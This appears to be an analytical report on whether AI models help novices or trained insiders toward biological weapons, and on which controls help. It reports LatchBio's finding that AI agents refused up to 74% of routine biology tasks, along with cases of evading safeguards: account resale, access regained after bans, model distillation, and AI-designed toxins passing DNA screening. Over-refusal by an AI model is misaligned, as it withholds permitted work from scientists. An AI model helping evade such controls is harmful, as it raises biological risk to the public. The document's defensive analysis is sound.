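Both trials used mid-2025 models from the same three companies, so the choice of models can't explain much of the difference in results. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a blog post comparing the trials, argues that they measured different things. The computer trial tested knowledge and reasoning, at which AI is already close to expert level or better, while the laboratory trial also tested whether people could do the physical work. A novice can complete a test question by copying a model's correct answer, but in the laboratory they still have to carry out the experiment.

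The scoring probably widened the gap. The computer trial counted correct answers, so it could detect partial improvement. The main laboratory result was a single pass or fail for each person, and nearly everyone failed.

AI may be able to teach some practical skills as well as facts. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists in a test of hands-on troubleshooting. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, suggested that what scientists call tacit knowledge may partly be a large number of scattered facts, which people can connect only through years of experience but a model can connect without it. In the laboratory trial, more than half of the people without AI completed a task that the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. This suggests that novices can learn some practical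 skills from text and video, but nearly everyone in both groups failed at tasks that required other skills.

### The models of late 2026

The laboratory trial is more than a year out of date. The main public evidence on newer models comes from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model before release.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, covers Claude Mythos 5.1, a version with looser biology safeguards that only vetted users can access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days later. Both companies treat these models as able to meaningfully help people with basic technical training towards a known biological weapon, though neither is certain. Anthropic calls its judgement conservative, and OpenAI says that trials in real laboratories "may ultimately change this conclusion".

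Both models do very well on written tests. On SecureBio's virology troubleshooting questions, Mythos 5.1 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 56%, while experts averaged 22%. Astra passed OpenAI's threshold on three of its four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. But one of those passes depended on counting refusals as correct answers, and OpenAI thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be useful. Astra scored 41% on the fourth test, which asks how to fix mistakes in commonly published procedures. That was below the threshold of 54%, the score a strong scientist with a doctorate would get.

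The two novice trials suggest that high scores on such tests may not carry over to a laboratory. Tests built around images from scientific papers may also miss the ambiguity of everyday results, according to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026), which introduced a set of 100 routine laboratory problems.

Neither Astra nor Mythos 5.1 reached its developer's higher threshold, which concerns helping experts create something new. Astra fell short on all four of OpenAI's current tests of biological design. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that took significant expertise to catch.

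The companies hold help for novices and help for experts to different standards, so a model that meets only the novice standard may still help experts. The novice standard requires only meaningful help with a known weapon, while Anthropic's higher threshold requires a model to replace one of a few world-leading specialists. A model could save a trained virologist months of work and still fall far short of the higher threshold.

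Anthropic has since released Claude Mythos 5.2, announced on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biology "rather than a distinct step change", so the September results for GPT-6 Astra are probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI's models can do.

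Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers a model about ten months older than Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Transformer reports that Google and Anthropic asked experts to try to get help with biological threats from Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, respectively. It says that models generally made experts faster but confused novices by agreeing with them too readily, leaving out detail and showing poor strategic judgement. Newer models may be less confusing, though Anthropic still found some of these faults in Mythos 5.1.

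### Trials with experienced people

By mid-2026, researchers and companies had published about a dozen trials that compared people with and without AI on biological tasks. None had tested experienced biologists in a laboratory. This is a serious gap, because experienced people know the equipment, ask better questions and notice more mistakes. If AI ever brings anyone close to making a catastrophic weapon, it will probably be experienced people before novices. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices.

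Companies have tested trained biologists on paper, usually by asking them to write a plan that other experts then scored. The best-known results come from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Model | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, January 2024) | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Internet only | On a ten-point scale, accuracy rose by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students |
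| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, November 2025) | Biologists with doctorates | Internet only | 1.97 times the score of the comparison group |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | Biologists with doctorates | Internet only | 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without, out of 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, September 2026) | A panel of biology experts | None | Experts rated the model's help at a median of 2 out of 4 |

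Only the GPT-4 trial compared experienced people with less experienced ones. The biologists improved more than three times as much as the students in accuracy, and twice as much in completeness. But neither group's gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is far behind current models.

Anthropic's trials are more recent and show that AI can substantially improve experts' written plans, but reviewers did not consider the best plans from the Mythos Preview trial fully workable. The experts' scores rose by a factor of somewhat less than two, compared with a fourfold gain for novices working at a computer. These ratios can't show who gained more, because the tasks were different and experts start from a higher baseline.

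The rating for Mythos 5.1 is an opinion, not a measured gain. A score of 2 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in the expert's knowledge of neighbouring fields. Biology experts who had also tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, rated the new model the same or lower. No expert has yet rated one of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading specialist.

AI could greatly help an insider who has most of the skills for an attack by filling gaps in neighbouring fields. Anthropic tested something close to this in a defensive exercise. Five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using AI. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of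 team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. This is plausible, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. But there were only five teams, and all of them used AI, so the exercise can't show how well the generalists would have done without it.

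Anthropic also found that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 tended to catch its errors, while people who didn't carried them into their plans. This is probably the best reason to expect experts to gain more in practice, because one uncorrected mistake can ruin an experiment. But expertise in one field may not help people catch AI errors in another. In a small 2025 study by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, trained biologists who used AI on an unfamiliar subject did slightly worse than those without it, although the difference could have been chance. False statements from the models misled some of the biologists who used them.

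Other evidence about experts is limited. In the laboratory trial, the benefit of AI did not clearly differ between participants with more and less biology experience, but all of them were close to beginners. The state-backed scientists whom Anthropic banned were experienced, but the company did not measure how much AI helped them.

### Agents that run biological tools

These trials mainly tested people asking a model for help. AI agents can also operate biological tools directly, which could help both novices and experts.

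With an AI agent, a novice would no longer need to understand the software. The Transformer journalist, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, struggled to understand the results in the public database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein shapes. An agent could explain such results in plain language. The Frontier Model Forum warns that non-experts might even use agents to adapt biological tools or build new ones for a narrow purpose.

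GovAI argues that an expert would mainly gain speed and scale, because an AI agent can combine several tools and use each result to improve the next attempt. The Frontier Model Forum says AI agents might also find patterns in biological data that people would miss, which could let experts make things that are currently impractical.

For now, AI design probably helps experts more than novices. Most of the AI-designed phages failed, and a novice with a similar list of designs could not tell which ones were good.

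Agents might also help experts less than their speed suggests, because some problems need more data rather than more computing. GovAI estimates that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train, while the protein structure data it learned from cost about $12 billion to collect over decades. Where nobody has collected the right data, an agent that writes code quickly may not get much further than a person would. GovAI thinks a lack of data may strongly constrain harmful uses, but is uncertain how much.

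The expert's advantage would shrink if a novice could design an experiment with AI and then have trained staff or an automated cloud laboratory carry it out, a scenario described in *From Protocol to Pipette*. The barriers in the laboratory trial would then largely disappear. Developers have begun to study such automation. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own, using harmless organisms. A simulation leaves out many of the practical problems that stopped the novices in 2025.

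### From a laboratory trial to a real attack

About 6% of participants in the laboratory trial finished the core tasks, but this does not estimate how often a novice would succeed in making a weapon. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, the materials and safety training. They also set the tasks separately, so nobody had to combine them into one project. A real attacker would have to obtain everything without attracting attention and then release the weapon effectively. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent in 1995, made the chemical but released it so badly that it killed far fewer people than it could have.

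In other ways the trial was harder than real life. Participants had at most 156 hours, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask anyone for help. An attacker might work for years, find a collaborator and use better models. The trial also measured an average, while a dangerous novice might be unusually talented or determined.

Five of the nine people who finished did so without AI. Apparently, a few novices can learn this kind of work in eight weeks from the internet alone if someone gives them a laboratory. This suggests that lacking a laboratory may be at least as big an obstacle as lacking instructions, but it doesn't show whether anyone with both would want to attack.

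To find out whether AI helps novices or experts more, researchers would need to test both in the same trial. They would recruit novices, biologists from neighbouring fields and specialists, and randomly assign some people in each group to use AI. Everyone would do the same harmless tasks, and the AI users would have current models with agents and biological tools. The tasks would have to be hard enough that some specialists failed and easy enough that some novices succeeded. Researchers would also need to score every step and report both the ratio of success rates with and without AI and the number of extra successes. Another group of novices could direct trained technicians, to test what happens when the novices' own manual skill no longer matters.

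Such a trial would be expensive. If 6% of novices succeeded without AI, researchers would need roughly 350 to 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The 2025 trial had about 77 in each. Experienced biologists are also harder to recruit than students, and their time costs more. Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and by then the companies had already released better models.

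## How likely each kind of person is to attack

Even a perfect trial would measure only what people can do with AI. Whether outsiders or insiders are the greater danger also depends on how many in each group would want to use a biological weapon. The evidence on this is much weaker than the evidence on skill, because researchers can't run an experiment on intent and there have been very few real attacks.

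### What the attack records show

The Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. *Bioterrorism* (Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, 2022) found 33 biological attacks in it between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people and injured 806. *Going Viral*, from CTC at West Point, gives 38 for the same years, and *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Facilitating Access to Biological Threats* (Center for Security Policy Studies, 2025) gives 36 out of 209,706. Each of these counts is about 0.02% of the attacks in the database.

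The number of attackers is even smaller. Tin and colleagues attribute most of the attacks to a single suspect in the United States, presumably because the database counts each anthrax letter separately. Those letters caused five of the nine deaths. Most of the injuries probably also come from one episode in 1984, when a religious cult in Oregon made about 751 people ill. Without these two cases, the fifty-year toll of biological terrorism would be four deaths and a few dozen injuries.

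The database leaves out crimes with no political motive, which are more common. Carus (1998) covered both kinds in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, which he last revised in early 2001, before the anthrax letters. He confirmed 180 cases during the twentieth century, but 137 were only threats or hoaxes. Someone obtained and used a biological agent in 21 cases, 16 of which were ordinary crimes. The most common criminal motive, where Carus could identify one, was to murder a particular person. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a later count of 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 terrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014, or about one of each a year. Only one of those terrorist incidents killed anyone.

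Training seems to have mattered a lot. In 36 of Carus's cases, the perpetrators had no known scientific or medical expertise. They obtained an agent in only six of those cases and used it in only one, in which a prisoner murdered a guard with HIV-infected blood. Some people who had a motive but no skill found a professional to help them. In two cases, one in 1910 and one in 1933, a man who wanted a relative dead enlisted a doctor to supply the agent.

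But trained people don't always have authorised access, and these records mostly don't show who had it. The database behind *Going Viral*, which had 107 biological incidents by 2017, sorts attackers into lone actors, small cells and formal organisations, so the article had to add its own category for a "rogue scientist" or insider. The records support the claim that trained people are more likely to succeed, but they can't show what share of attackers were insiders.

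The public record also misses plots that failed early or that the police kept quiet. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives the example of ricin, a plant toxin. The public record contains about eight US ricin incidents this century, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If they are right, the public record understates intent by a factor of more than 30.

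### Aum Shinrikyo and attackers with access

The most striking failure in these records is Aum Shinrikyo's. The Japanese cult wanted to kill large numbers of people as part of a plan to seize control of the country. The national security analyst Peter Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that the cult had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and recruited talented scientists. It still failed in ten attempts to use biological agents in a city, according to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*. The cult's attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people by Bergen's count, used a chemical weapon.

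People with authorised access have done more harm with far fewer resources. Mitsuru Suzuki, a Japanese doctor and bacteriologist, infected at least 66 people with typhoid and dysentery before his arrest in 1966. Carus reports that the victims included patients and other medical staff, and that Suzuki was apparently angry about his treatment as a trainee. The anthrax letters are another example, if the FBI was right to blame an insider. *From pandemics to preparedness* cites a 1997 dysentery outbreak among laboratory workers as a sign of what insiders could do.

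The Oregon cult, the Rajneeshees, is harder to classify because it was a hostile group, but a nurse ran its biological work with help from a trained laboratory technician. Its members contaminated restaurant salad bars to make local people too ill to vote in an election. About 45 people went to hospital and nobody died. The Rajneeshees probably succeeded where Aum failed because they attempted something much easier.

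That difference in aims weakens the comparison. Suzuki and the Rajneeshees never tried to kill thousands of people, so their success doesn't show that they could have. No insider is known to have caused mass deaths with a biological weapon either. The cases do suggest that money and scientific degrees are poor substitutes for experience with the particular agent. That puts an outsider without AI at a disadvantage, but the cases don't show how much of that experience AI could replace. Transformer raises the possibility that today's models might have helped Aum with the planning it got wrong in Tokyo.

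### Why most attackers choose guns

Most people who want to kill strangers have easier ways to do it than with biological weapons. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from a Washington think tank. The brief argues that terrorist groups are usually conservative about technology because a failed experiment wastes money and may expose them to the police. Most groups also have supporters whom they don't want to infect. The brief predicts that AI will make low-level attackers modestly more competent, mainly with methods they already use.

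In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni likewise asks why an angry loner would attempt a difficult biological project when he could buy a rifle and attack a shopping mall. He accepts that an unrestricted AI model could help with some steps, but doubts it would solve the problems of obtaining the right strain and spreading it. He also challenges people who warn of AI-enabled attacks to name a terrorist group that has such a plan.

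The comparison with guns is persuasive about the typical attacker. Bergen points out that the gunman who murdered 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016 killed about ten times as many people as the anthrax letters, with no training from any terrorist group. Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and once ruled more people than live in New York City, but it never made anything more advanced than crude chemical weapons. Bergen also describes ricin plots in Britain, Germany and India between 2003 and 2025, none of which led to an attack.

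Fear of such weapons has also done harm. Bergen recalls that the anthrax letters helped convince President George W. Bush's administration that terrorists were acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and that this preoccupation contributed to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Iraq turned out to have no such weapons to give terrorists. Anyone who asks governments to act on a frightening but unproven threat should explain why this case differs from Iraq.

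Bergen ends his article worried about AI, partly because the warnings now come from the heads of AI companies and not from politicians. This is a weak reason, because those executives know what their models can do but have no special knowledge of how many people want to start an epidemic. His evidence on education is a better reason. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks and found that more than half had attended university, and that more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject. Many terrorists would therefore count as novices in the AI companies' sense rather than as complete beginners.

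The argument about guns is also weakest for the people who matter most here, because someone who wants to kill millions can't do it with a rifle. CSIS makes an exception for cults and for what the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society as a whole and have no supporters to protect. Such people are rare, but Carus identified at least two groups with this kind of aim in the twentieth century, Aum and R.I.S.E. R.I.S.E. was a small group in 1970s Chicago that wanted to kill most of humanity and start again, and the police arrested its leaders before they could act. Mauroni is probably right that few people could name a group like this today, but R.I.S.E. was also little known before the arrests.

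### The biologists who never attack

The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Transformer offers this as some reassurance about AI. If lack of knowledge were the only barrier to biological weapons, a country with so many trained biologists should have seen more attacks. Batalis, the biosecurity researcher, told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon".

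As a rough calculation, suppose that the country had awarded 10,000 of these doctorates a year for 25 years, and that none of the recipients had carried out a deadly biological attack. Together they would have lived a little over three million years since graduating. With no attacks in that time, the true rate is unlikely to be much above one attack per million biologists a year. It could also be a hundred times lower, since we would expect to see no attacks at that rate either.

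The usual reply is that this record comes from a time when few people had both the skill and the desire to attack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI will change this by lending intelligence to people who are "malicious (but otherwise average)". If that happens, we can't use the good behaviour of biologists to predict future attacks, because the new attackers will not be biologists.

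This reply is right about outsiders. The evidence about people with doctorates shows that skill rarely produces intent, but not what people who already have the intent would do with more skill. Carus's cases are more relevant to that question and suggest that lack of training stopped many people. But some of those people were only making threats, and others might have given up anyway.

The argument from doctorates is much stronger for insiders, because many of them are trained biologists, and the record suggests that trained biologists hardly ever attack. AI may make malicious insiders more capable, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to increase their number. Anyone who prioritizes insiders therefore has to argue either that even a very low rate of attack is too high, given the damage one insider could do, or that insiders who attack are much more likely to succeed than other attackers.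 Both positions are reasonable, though the number of attacks so far offers little support for either.

### GovAI's model of the risk

Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, has made the most detailed public attempt to combine skill and intent in one estimate. The model covers one scenario, in which a lone attacker or a group of up to five people makes a known virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It multiplies six inputs. Four of them differ between types of people:

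| Input | Biologists with a laboratory doctorate | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus in a working laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% to 0.1% |
| Share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside one | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Share of capable people who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |

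The other two inputs are the same for everyone. Righetti estimates that about 20% of attacks would grow into an epidemic, and that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average.

If AI gives no further help, the model estimates that about 89,000 people could make such a virus and that the chance of an epidemic is 0.15% a year (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%), or roughly one every 700 years. The expected toll is about 2,000 deaths a year, averaged over many years with no deaths and very few with millions.

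Righetti then supposes that a trial finds AI raising the graduates' success rate in the laboratory from 1% to 11%, and that AI also helps with planning. The 2025 laboratory trial found no sign of such a gain. Righetti estimates that in this scenario the number of capable people would rise to 981,000, the chance of an epidemic to about 1% a year (range 0.15% to 12.75%), and expected deaths to 14,000 a year. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the model gave a median estimate of 0.6% a year for the chance of an epidemic in the same scenario. They had already read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

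The scenario also changes who is likely to attack. In Righetti's central estimates, biologists with doctorates make about 70% of attempts by capable people before the AI improvement and about 20% after it. These estimates suggest that trained people are the greater worry while AI gives novices little practical help, but that novices become the greater worry if that help becomes large.

However, the model sorts people by training rather than access. It also covers only people who make a virus themselves, so it leaves out an insider who takes one from a lab freezer. That omission probably makes insiders look less dangerous than they are. The model also excludes states and larger groups.

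Discussions of AI often overlook that would-be attackers give up. Drawing on past plots and a survey, Righetti estimates that only about 8% of people willing to spend a month working on an attack would persist for a year. Most of the graduates who could succeed today would need at least six months. AI would add many successful novices only if it helped them succeed before they lost interest or switched to something easier.

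The estimate of intent is the weakest part of the model. Known biological plots suggest a rate of about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. A comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents gives a rate ten times higher. Many specialists and forecasters in a separate survey gave figures much higher than either, though Righetti suspected that some had misunderstood the question.

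Intent may also depend on skill. People are more likely to try something they expect to work, so Righetti assumes that AI help on this scale would double the share of novices who try. Raising skill and intent together could increase expected deaths much more than raising either alone. In one test of the model, raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their intent to one in a million left expected deaths below 33,000. Raising both brought expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

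### A worked example

A simpler calculation shows how much the comparison between insiders and outsiders depends on intent. It multiplies the number of people able to act by the share who try each year and by their chance of success. All the numbers are invented, and they start with the two groups equally dangerous:

| Group | People able to act | Share who try each year | Chance of success | Successful attacks a year |
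|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, at the start | 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.001 |
| Insiders, at the start | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 10% | 0.001 |
| Novices, after AI makes ten times as many able to act | 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.01 |
| Insiders, after AI makes them slightly more capable | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 15% | 0.0015 |

At the start, each group would produce one successful attack every thousand years. AI then adds 0.009 attacks a year through the new novices and 0.0005 through the improvement among insiders. On these numbers, its effect on novices is 18 times as large, and a government should worry mainly about outsiders.

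But this assumes that a novice and an insider are equally likely to try. If insiders were 18 times as likely to try, AI would add the same number of attacks through each group. If they were 50 times as likely, AI would add almost three times as many attacks through insiders as through novices, even though it made each insider only slightly more capable.

Nobody knows that ratio well enough to say whether it is above or below 18. Righetti's central estimates make biologists with doctorates ten times as likely to attempt an attack as science graduates and 30 times as likely as everyone else. These estimates cover trained people in general, and insiders might be more dangerous because they have the means at hand, or less dangerous because employers vet them. Righetti's 90% range for the biologists' intent spans a factor of 100, from 0.03 to 3 per million, while the ranges for their number and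 their laboratory success each span a factor of ten.

More trials could narrow the estimates of success, and better statistics could narrow the estimates of the number of people, but neither would reveal much about intent. Righetti suggests that government agencies may be able to estimate intent better because they hold private information about plots. But they would still have few cases to work from, and they would mostly know about the people who got caught.

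## Controls that act on outsiders

Nobody can reliably tell which outsiders want to start an epidemic, so most controls limit what any outsider can get. An AI company can filter its model's answers, close accounts, protect the model from theft and restrict its most advanced biology capabilities to people it has checked, and a DNA supplier can refuse an order. Each control covers a different step, and each lets through people who have, or appear to have, a legitimate reason.

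### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier screens the text of requests and answers. It works best against a novice who asks a public chatbot for help with a known weapon, because novices have the most to ask and know the least about what an ordinary research question looks like. It is much worse at stopping trained people. Anthropic concluded from its September cases that it can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical areas, so a classifier on its own can't both allow beneficial work and prevent harmful work. A classifier also covers only the model it runs on.

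Most of the evidence that classifiers work comes from the companies that run them. Anthropic points to its two gain-of-function cases, in which the classifier blocked one grant application and kept another virologist on the company's weakest models. These cases are evidence, but a company can count only the misuse it notices. Teran (2026) reports in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review of the field for NTI, that SecureBio was unsure how well the biological safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would withstand attempts to get around them. Anthropic described the catastrophic biological risk remaining with its safeguards in place as "very low but not negligible".

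The number of novices a classifier stops would be more useful to know, but the largest laboratory trial of novices can't show it because the researchers switched the classifiers off. A third group using the ordinary public models would have provided that number.

### The cost of filtering by content

Filters also block honest scientists. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes an attempt to measure how often. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, ran the test with American Wetware. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 constructed threats, fictional projects that resembled real research but concealed a hazard. The team gave both sets to 16 combinations of an AI model and the software that runs it as an agent.

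The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the constructed threats. Nearly all refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the threats. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more threats (a correlation of 0.91), so stricter models stopped more threats mainly by refusing more requests overall. Anthropic's Opus models were the strictest on both.

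The test was hard on filters because the experts wrote the threats to look harmless. The very poor results are therefore weak evidence of how filters handle a novice who asks openly, the case Anthropic's classifier is meant for. The gap between the two refusal rates was also wider for work that needs stricter laboratory safety precautions, where some extra caution is reasonable.

The organisers also have an interest in the result, since people who build tools for biologists benefit when models refuse less. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware described daily "frustration" when using frontier AI for bioengineering. But Teran's interviews with experts also suggested that safeguards often hinder harmless work. The exact rates may already be out of date, because companies keep adjusting their filters. For example, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% in August.

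Asking a model to consider the risk might help a little. When LatchBio asked agents to judge whether someone should do a task, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the threats, compared with 13% when it asked them to do the work. However, GPT-5.5 also rejected 20% of the routine tasks when judging them, compared with 4% when doing them. The model may have become more suspicious in general without getting much better at recognising threats. LatchBio calls these estimates preliminary because the company's outer filter often blocked a task before the model could decide.

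Even a fairly good filter will mostly block honest requests, because dangerous ones are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one biology request in 10,000 conceals a threat, and that a model refuses 40% of honest requests and 30% of threats. For every threat it stops, it will refuse about 13,000 honest requests. A company might accept this to prevent an epidemic, but many of the scientists it turned away would look for a more permissive model.

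### Account checks and bans

Account checks cover details such as a customer's identity, location and payment method. A ban comes later, after the company has noticed something wrong. These measures are probably most useful against someone with one identity and limited determination. That may describe many novices, but none of Anthropic's five biology cases involved a novice, so they provide no evidence on this.

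Anyone with a real name, a valid bank card and an address in a permitted country will pass the check. Ana, the university researcher, would pass, and so would a novice with no criminal record. A check on the account holder may also miss the person using the account. In one of the five cases, the account belonged to a reseller, and more than a dozen unrelated customers sent tens of thousands of messages through it within days.

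Bans have made access more expensive for organised groups but have not ended it. The platform that served the military institute's virologists soon regained access to Claude after it was banned. Anthropic had a similar experience with commercial rivals that were copying its models. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

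The investigation that leads to a ban may be more useful than the ban itself. In the military case, the classifier had already blocked the grant application, but Anthropic investigated further because it was concerned about the institution as well as the biology. It found a service with dozens of researchers and reported it to the authorities.

The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants this kind of reporting to become routine. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) describes passing signs of misuse to the police as an "increasingly crucial complement" to refusals and access controls. An AI company needs evidence of misuse before it can report it, and Anthropic considers it necessary to retain some data on how customers use its models, though many honest companies would prefer that nobody keep records of their unpublished research.

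### Security of model weights

Security for model weights protects the files that make up the model. It stops skilled intruders who want a model without its filters, and so also protects against anyone they might give a copy to. A company can't recall a stolen file, whereas it can correct a bad filter or close an account it missed.

Controls on access to model weights deliberately let in staff who need the weights for their work. They also don't stop rivals from copying the model through distillation, which doesn't require access to the files. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a copying campaign by Alibaba.

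There is little public evidence on how well this security works. The security levels in the companies' frameworks are goals, and the public can't tell from them whether a real attempt at theft would fail. A company might also not notice a theft, or might have reasons to keep quiet about one.

The protection is also temporary, because it matters only until someone publishes a comparable model. If that takes a year, the delay may still be very valuable, provided governments and DNA suppliers use it to improve other defences. Many biological AI tools can't be protected this way, because their developers have already published the weights. Guerra, of RAND, told Axios that open-source biological tools and data were more concerning than those of drug companies, which already restrict access.

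### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthesis screening checks DNA orders and the customers who place them. It can stop an outsider who got all the necessary advice from an unfiltered model, or never used AI, but still needs to buy the material. Customers with no institutional affiliation and no plausible project are the easiest to refuse.

Ana's orders would probably go through, since she works at a known university on a project that explains them. So would the orders of anyone who finds a supplier that doesn't screen. Screening also doesn't cover every source of dangerous material. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on other parts of the supply chain, including contract research companies, automated laboratories and live pathogens.

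Direct evidence that screening has stopped an attacker is hard to find, and some of the evidence on its quality will stay private on purpose. One of Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 is that would-be attackers can't work out which suppliers might let an order through. It also wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The industry presumably doesn't meet these goals yet.

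AI has also made screening harder. Microsoft found that some AI-designed toxins could get past suppliers' checks, so suppliers had to patch their software. Monrad and colleagues write that many current screening methods may need further patches. They remain optimistic about screening, but say they would give it a lower priority if it proved less robust than they had hoped. This is a significant admission because Sentinel Bio has spent years promoting screening.

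Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and they expect similar results in the United States. But that ratio depends on how often attacks would happen without screening, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. The analysis is therefore better evidence that screening is cheap than that its benefits are this large, and the low cost is already plausible because free screening software exists.

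### The law in the United States, Britain and the EU

A government can recommend synthetic nucleic acid screening in voluntary guidance, make it a condition of public funding, or require it by law. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares these three options. In late 2026, Britain was using voluntary guidance, the United States was making screening a condition of public funding, and the EU was debating a legal requirement.

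| | Current position | Who has to comply | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Federal policy of 5 November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want their business | Two bills in Congress, neither passed by mid-November |
| **United Kingdom** | Government guidance for all users and suppliers | Nobody, by law | Ministers were considering legislation in August 2026 |
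| **European Union** | No EU-wide duty to screen, and national rules that differ or don't exist | Depends on the country | A regulation that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 |

The American policy replaces a 2024 framework. That framework already made federal funding conditional on buying from suppliers that screen, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a US health department page. The main change is in enforcement. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers used to vouch for themselves, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test them and verify their screening systems. Suppliers must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

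A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. The violation can also count against the researcher's institution, which gives universities a good reason to watch what their staff order.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Except in limited offline use, a machine must block any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised. But this applies only to new machines. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, worries about the many already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy old machines back but doesn't require it. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing these machines.

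The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. This is odd for a control on outsiders, because the people it requires to use certified suppliers are mostly scientists at established institutions, like Ana. A hostile stranger would probably pay privately, and the policy affects them only if suppliers decide to screen all their customers. The biologist Kevin Esvelt hopes they will, but NTI points out that nothing requires it and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost.

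The policy may also not last. A future president can revise it without Congress, and NIST's duties depend on funding that nobody has guaranteed. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, considers verified screening real progress but notes that NIST has a lot to do in a short time.

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), could fill these gaps. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules and would require suppliers to screen orders, verify customers and submit to audits. Civil penalties could reach $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill. Teran reports that analysts doubt the bill's approach would be enough for AI-designed sequences.

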